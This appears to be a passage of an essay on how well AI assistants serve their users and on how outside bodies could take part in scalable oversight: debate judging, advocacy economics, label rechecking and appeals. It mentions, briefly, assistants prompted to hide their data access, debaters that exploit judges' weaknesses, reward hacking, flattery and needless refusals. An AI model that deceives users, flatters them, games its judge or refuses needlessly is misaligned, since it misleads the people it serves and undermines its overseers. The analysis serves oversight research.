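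### Assistants that make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check only if it catches the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of the difference may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, and those might mislead people too.

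Suppose the bank's chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and Lena's assistant is equally accurate. If their mistakes were unrelated, the assistant would get about one of those 10 wrong, with only a one-in-three chance of giving the same wrong answer. But questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. If the assistant gets five of the 10 wrong and gives the same wrong answer as the chatbot in 60% of those cases, it will confirm three of the chatbot's mistakes. It will disagree with the other seven, but two of its own answers to those will also be wrong.

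Choosing an assistant from a different company gives the user only limited protection against shared mistakes. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched in their mistakes only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. In a second set of 349 models, the difference was about seven points. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

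Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a version of the test with an answer key.

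Both studies measured similarity with multiple-choice questions and mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models answering open questions. The same problem would affect debate between AI systems, because an opponent that shares a misconception cannot expose it. An assistant is more useful when its checks do not depend on its own judgement. Lena's assistant could recalculate the interest with a simple program and show her the clause in the agreement, and neither check would fail just because both models had learned the same mistake.

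### Bargaining between unequal assistants

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have better AI assistants than others. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees each told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then traded with one another for a week without asking the employees to approve anything. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the actual goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

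For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences are substantial. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference.

The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. They had seen the results of all four markets when they answered, whereas ordinary users would see only their own deal and would be even less likely to notice. However, the participants were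 volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic sells both models, so an outside study with ordinary customers would be more convincing.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations over electronics, vehicles and property. When they compared stronger and weaker models, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong one.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from the retail price |
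|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |

On a $1,000 laptop, a buyer using GPT-3.5 would pay about $31 more than one using DeepSeek-R1. Using a weak model cost sellers more than it cost buyers, but weak buyer models also made more serious mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a price above its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some models revealed the user's budget to the seller and then paid more than the retail price. These models are now old, and newer ones may avoid these mistakes. Customers could still be at a disadvantage, though, if companies can afford better models than they can.

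### Whose interests the assistant serves

A capable assistant may still work for someone other than its user. Its supplier might earn commission from sellers, or might also have built the chatbot the user is complaining about. Whitt borrows security expert Bruce Schneier's term "double agent" for an assistant that seems to serve its user while serving the company behind it. Some prompts in AISPA show how this could work. One instructed the model to use a person's information in its replies without revealing that it had access to that information, and another instructed it never to suggest ending a conversation.

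The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a remedy in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), before such assistants existed. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, owes a duty of loyalty. Balkin argued that some online companies are similar because users must trust them with sensitive information and cannot see what they do with it, so they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's, and companies could still make money from users' data as long as they did not betray users' trust.

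Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a duty to users could conflict with these. Khan and Pozen also doubted that a company could be loyal to users while earning its money from advertising aimed at them. A strict duty would end that business, while a mild one would change little. They feared that the proposal would make large platforms look more trustworthy and distract from stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

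Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* argues similarly. Their argument seems right, since asset managers have shareholders and still owe duties to their clients. Balkin also replied that fiduciary duties could work alongside competition law. The objection about advertising is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what a company has reason to do when nobody is monitoring it.

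For personal assistants, the strength of that objection depends on how the supplier makes money. A supplier that charges users a subscription has less reason to mislead them than one that takes commission from sellers. A law could ban such commissions, which would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty. A user whose assistant recommends an expensive credit card sees only a plausible recommendation, but a regulator could look for the payment in the supplier's accounts. If the supplier favoured its own products instead, there would be no payment to find. The regulator would have to give the assistant many shopping requests and check whether it recommended those products more often than their price and quality justified.

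## Where intermediaries could fit in scalable oversight

A regulator that tests a finished assistant can find only the faults that remain after training. An intermediary could also take part in the training. Developers train a model on judgments of its answers, and scalable oversight methods are meant to keep those judgments accurate. The people who make, guide or check the judgments don't have to work for the developer.

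| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Step it mainly helps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of a debate | Arguments from two AI systems | A verdict that rewards one of them | Detection | Tried in experiments, but not by bodies representing users |
| Sponsor of one debater | Money, evidence and instructions | Arguments for the users' side | Detection | Inferred from economic theory |
| Author of standards | The views of experts or the public | Written rules for judges or models | Detection and effect | Tried on a small scale |
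| Rechecker of training labels | A random sample of labels | An estimated error rate and a list of mistakes | Honest report | Inferred from audits in other fields |
| Appeal body | Complaints about particular answers | Rulings that developers use in training | Reach and effect | Proposed |

### Judging a debate

A consumer organisation could recruit a panel of users to judge debates, and the developer could use their verdicts to train the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well such a panel would do. The researchers wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, each with a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement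 before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| What the judges received | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One consultant's case for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several judges' votes weighted and combined | 45.8% | 65.3% |

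Debate clearly helped, but individual judges still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. Even with weighted voting, about a third of the training labels would reward the wrong debater. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read one debate did better on a different question about the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

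AI judges would be cheaper, but debate did not reliably help them. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The make-up of a panel also matters. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. An intermediary that can recruit many kinds of users may therefore have an advantage over a developer that hires similar people or runs several copies of one model.

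Judging debates does not improve reach, because the developer decides what the systems debate. If the developer never includes questions about eviction deadlines, the panel will never learn of faults in those answers. The debaters may also learn what persuades the panel. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The intermediary could check for this by slipping in questions with known answers and tracking whether its panel gets worse at judging them.

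The panel would do more damage by approving a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same.

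### Why two partisans can find more than one investigator

An intermediary could sponsor one of the debaters instead of judging the debate. It would choose and pay for an AI system to argue for users, and supply evidence from its own complaint files. Economists studying courts and governments have examined whether paying for an advocate is better than paying for a neutral investigation.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation that wants the truth might still rely on partisans. In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision-maker can move a policy one way, move it the other way, or leave it alone. There may be evidence for either change, but finding it takes effort. The decision-maker cannot prove how hard anyone looked, so it has to base rewards on the final decision. If someone finds evidence for both changes,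 it cancels out and the policy stays as it is.

Suppose an official is deciding whether to tighten, loosen or keep a chatbot's rule on drug doses. Looking for reasons to tighten the rule costs $1,000 and has a 40% chance of finding some. Looking for reasons to loosen it has the same cost and the same chance. The official changes the rule only if the evidence is all on one side.

First, suppose one investigator gets a bonus whenever the rule changes. One search gives a 40% chance of the bonus. A second search raises that to only 48%, because it may turn up evidence that cancels what the first one found. Each search costs the investigator $1,000, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 for the extra 8 points to cover the second search. On average, the official pays 0.48 × $12,500 = $6,000 for $2,000 of work.

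Now suppose two advocates each look for evidence on one side and get a bonus only if the rule changes in their favor. Each has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of earning it, so a bonus of about $4,167 is enough, on average, to cover the cost of a search. The expected cost is $1,000 per advocate, or $2,000 in total.

In general, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the smallest bonuses that produce both searches are

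one investigator: *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

each of two advocates: *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)]

If *x* is 50% or more, a single investigator won't make the second search for any bonus of this kind, because that search is at least as likely to destroy a case as to create one. The advocates don't have this problem, because neither loses anything by finding evidence for their own side.

The argument depends on effort being hard to observe. If back-checks can show how carefully an investigator looked, as they did with pollution readings in Gujarat, the official can pay for careful work directly and has less need for partisans.

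Beniers and colleagues add that the order of the searches matters. If both advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other can only restore the status quo. The other advocate will then stop looking unless the official also pays for that outcome, which sometimes means paying advocates who found nothing. If one advocate searches first, the official can set the second one's reward after seeing the result. In the example, once the first advocate had found evidence, a $2,500 bonus for keeping the rule unchanged would be enough to make the second one search. Searching in turn slows the decision or leaves less time for each search. An AI debate in which a critic responds to a finished answer follows the same order.

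### Unequal advocates and uninformed judges

The comparison assumes the two advocates are equally good at finding evidence. Suppose there is good evidence on both sides, so the rule should stay as it is, but the company's advocate has an 80% chance of finding the evidence for its side and the users' advocate has only a 20% chance.

| What the official sees | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the company's evidence | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
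| Only the users' evidence | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% |

The official wrongly sides with the company 16 times as often as with the users, even though both advocates are honest. An official who knew that one advocate was weaker could allow for it. Suppose there was a 50% chance, before the search, that the users had good evidence. If their weak advocate finds none, the official should lower that chance only to 44%, compared with 17% if a strong advocate had found none.

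*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the role of the judge's knowledge. In its model, the parties already have the information and can hide it but not forge it. Suppose a company has a safety score between 0 and 100. A judge who knows that the score exists, and that the company wants to look safe, can treat silence as a score of zero. Any company with a better score then gains by revealing it, so the judge learns the truth without hearing from an opponent. A judge who has never heard of the test cannot make this inference from silence.

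Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties is not generally enough when the judge is naive or poorly informed. It can make up for the judge's ignorance if the parties' interests conflict strongly enough, since each will then reveal what the other would rather hide. But the users' advocate can reveal only the information it has. A sponsored debater without access to the company's test results may argue well and still leave the judge ignorant of the main fact.

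Neither model accounts for invented evidence, which language models can easily produce. The debate would need a way to check sources, such as the software that marked genuine quotations in the experiments with science fiction stories.

Competition can sometimes help even when none of the AI systems shares the user's interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Every system wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its sponsor's drug. One company's sale is another's loss, so the biases cancel out when the systems' goals are averaged, which leaves the doctor's goal. More formally, if *u* is the value of an outcome to the user and *U*<sub>1</sub> to *U*<sub>*k*</sub> are its values to the *k* systems, the condition is that

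*u* ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*U*<sub>*k*</sub> + *c*

for some constant *c* and some weights *w* that are not negative. When this holds, and the user responds to the systems in the best possible way, Collina and colleagues prove that the user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned system, provided such a system could have taught the user which action was best.

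The condition fails if all the systems are biased in the same direction. If every drug company's system favours patented drugs over cheaper generic ones, no set of positive weights removes the bias. A sponsor could help by adding a system with the opposite bias. For example, a health charity could fund one that favours generics, and the doctor would not have to trust it any more than the others.

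In another version of the model, the user tests each system and then uses only the one that gives the best results on average. Non-expert users could not do this, but an intermediary could run the tests for them. The guarantee would then depend on how well the intermediary's tests matched what users cared about.

### Writing the standards that judges apply

An organisation too small to judge a million answers can still write the rules that others use to judge them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example from Forum AI, which builds evaluations. Forum AI's staff interviewed senior professionals about real AI answers, asking what they had noticed and what would have changed their minds. The staff then turned the recurring reasoning into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of answers, and engineers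 adjusted an AI judge until it gave similar labels.

The first standards covered news. The experts judged whether answers were neutral, and their agreement with one another was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge's F1 score against their consensus was 0.86. Frontier models that had not gone through this process did much worse at assessing an answer's sources. These results come from the organisation that built the judge. They measure agreement with experts, which would be high even if the experts all overlooked the same problem.

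Handling disagreement among experts is harder to automate. When reasonable experts differ deeply, Goldfarb and colleagues refer the question to a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. The AI judge then learns the majority's answer, and users cannot tell from its verdicts that the experts were divided.

Some developers also use written principles in training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles called a constitution. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that the public should write the constitution. People would first learn about the subject and submit ideas. A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives would then draft the text in private, and the public would debate and ratify it. Governments would require developers of powerful models to train them on the ratified constitution.

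In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a more modest version called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the outcome. Participants only had to say how they wanted a model to behave, which non-experts can do, and did not have to judge whether any answer was correct. But researchers still had to turn the participants' statements into a usable list, and no law required Anthropic to keep using it.

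Standards also fail when they are too vague or too detailed. Legal scholars writing about AI constitutions warn that different judges will apply an abstract principle differently, and that a very specific set of rules becomes too complicated to use. A standard also cannot supply knowledge that a judge lacks. A rule against discouraging valid legal claims is useless to a judge, human or AI, who cannot tell which claims are valid.

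### Rechecking training labels

When people label a model's answers for training, companies commonly have a second person label some of the same answers. An outside body that represents users could do this second labeling, which would extend the idea of the Gujarat back-checks. The developer would give the intermediary a large batch of labeled answers, and the intermediary would pick a random sample and judge those answers again.

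If 1% of the labels are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. If the checker recognises only half of the errors, each check has a 0.5% chance of exposing one, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or about 78%. Raising it back to 95% would take about 600 checks.

An AI checker may do much worse, because it may repeat the mistakes of the AI judge that wrote the labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation between different models in one group was 0.24. If two judges each have error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the second judge misses a share *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) of the first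 one's errors. The table applies this formula to labels with a 1% error rate, though the correlations come from tests with other error rates.

| Checker | Share of errors recognised | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 100% | 95% |
| A different AI model, *ρ* = 0.24 | 75% | 90% |
| A person who recognises half the errors | 50% | 78% |
| The same AI model again, *ρ* = 0.95 | 5% | 14% |

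*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that a second judge made by retraining the same base model from a different random starting point was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge.

Finding one error is also a weak standard. If the intermediary finds three errors in 300 labels, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. At a 1% error rate, a batch of a million labels contains 10,000 mistakes, and correcting the sampled labels would fix about three of them. The benefit would have to come from labellers taking more care because somebody may check their work, or from the developer tracing the cause of the errors and redoing all the labels it affected.

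The checker will make mistakes too. Suppose it recognises half of the wrong labels and objects to 1% of the correct ones. In a sample of 300, it would on average find 1.5 real errors and raise three false alarms. Two-thirds of its objections would be wrong, so the developer would have good reason to ignore them. A third person, who did not know who gave which label, could settle each disagreement before it went into the report.

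An intermediary's complaint files would be useful here. Suppose 1% of the labels concern welfare benefits and a fifth of those are wrong. These errors make up 0.2% of all labels, so a perfect checker with a random sample of 300 has a 45% chance of finding one. If complaints have already pointed to welfare advice, the checker can sample 30 welfare labels at random and have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>30</sup>) of finding an error. The intermediary would still need a random sample of the other labels to find faults that nobody had complained about.

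All these figures depend on the checker's ability staying the same, but training the model may reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when a model learns from human approval, its remaining errors will mostly be ones that people are least likely to notice. A checker who recognised half the mistakes in last year's model might recognise a tenth of those in this year's, and would report an improvement because they found fewer. Planting known errors in the sample would show how many the checker catches, but only for the kinds of error that somebody already knows how to plant.

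### Appeals that return to training

An appeal body would take complaints about individual answers, decide whether the answers broke a rule, and send its findings to the developer. *Public Constitutional AI* proposes an "AI Court" where anyone who believed that an AI system had violated the public constitution could bring a case. The court would publish its rulings, and developers would use them as examples when training new models. For instance, if the court found that a lending system had refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, later systems could learn from that ruling not to do the same.

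Something like this could also exist inside an organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of human oversight in a hospital. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, a developer watches for declining performance over many reports, and a compliance officer may use patients' reports to require the hospital to have the model retrained. Gaube and colleagues stress that overseers need the understanding to see when to intervene and the power to do so. An outside appeal body would have that power only if a law or contract gave it. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, has been given such power over individual posts but not over the company's policies.

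Rulings would have more effect under the proposal, because one ruling could change answers for everyone. The proposal would do less for the person who complained. Developers cannot retrain a model after every ruling, so they would apply the finding only at the next retraining, and the complainant would need a separate remedy. A single example among millions might also make no noticeable difference to the new model, so the appeal body would have to test the model with many variations of the original case.

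Training on appeals could make a model worse if some faults produce more complaints than others. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 mistakes by needlessly refusing to help and another 100 by telling people what they want to hear. Thirty people appeal against a refusal, but only two of the people who were told something pleasant discover that it was false and appeal. If the body upholds every appeal, the developer receives 30 examples of needless refusal and two of flattery, and the model may learn to please people more. Adding rulings on a random sample of ordinary conversations would correct some of the imbalance.

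*Public Constitutional AI* also suggests that models could cite the precedents behind their answers, so that people could challenge them. The citations would give people arguments to check, but would not necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that a model's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible and still leave out what influenced it.

### How training a model differs from governing a company

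Debate training uses the judge's verdict to change how the debater behaves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how systems could learn to be honest through reinforcement learning if the debate's rules reward honesty. There is some evidence that such training works. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, and Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate led to less of it than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

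A court ruling changes what a company expects to pay and leaves its managers to decide how to respond. They may fix the fault, but they may also settle, appeal, withhold documents or lobby for a different law. In debate experiments, the experimenters control which moves an AI debater can make, and they can run the debate thousands of times until its behaviour changes. Success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that an adversarial process would make a company honest. For each of the five roles, a verdict can affect training only if the company cooperates or the law compels it to.

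Developers and users also need different guarantees. The question in the safety case sketch is whether a system that still makes errors at some known rate could cause an unacceptable outcome. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), prover-estimator debate, a recent protocol, guarantees its results only on average over many cases. That might be enough for a developer training a model. But Marie Noon needed a correct decision about her own Medicaid claim, however well the system handled everyone else's.

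Debate experiments measure accuracy against an answer key, but many of users' disputes are about values and have no answer key. Theoretical work avoids this problem by defining correct answers in terms of human judgments, as Zhang and colleagues explain, but that doesn't settle whose judgments to use when users disagree. In the earlier medical assistant example, a debate might establish how often the assistant was wrong at each setting, but not how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous mistake. An intermediary could use debate for the first question and a publicly agreed standard for the second.

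The number of judgments needed is a more practical obstacle. *Public Constitutional AI* describes Delphi, a research system trained to give moral verdicts on more than 1.7 million judgments by people across the United States. By comparison, 331 complaints led to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's Robodebt inquiry. Even 1.7 million judgments did not make Delphi consistent, since its verdict on killing a tyrant changed from wrong to okay when the question capitalized "Tyrant".

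Debate may reduce the work that each judgment takes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge needs to inspect no more than log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits of a debate about a computation with *s* elementary operations, or about 33 bits for a billion operations. The proof applies to problems with a precise mathematical form and assumes that the judge reads each bit correctly. Inspecting fewer bits also does not reduce the number of debates that somebody has to judge.

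An intermediary with a few hundred cases a year could use them as tests instead of training labels. If it found that a chatbot gave tenants the wrong deadline for answering an eviction claim, it could write 100 versions of the question with different dates, states and wordings, have a lawyer confirm the answers, and run the questions on every new version of the model. It would have to keep some questions secret and replace them from time to time.
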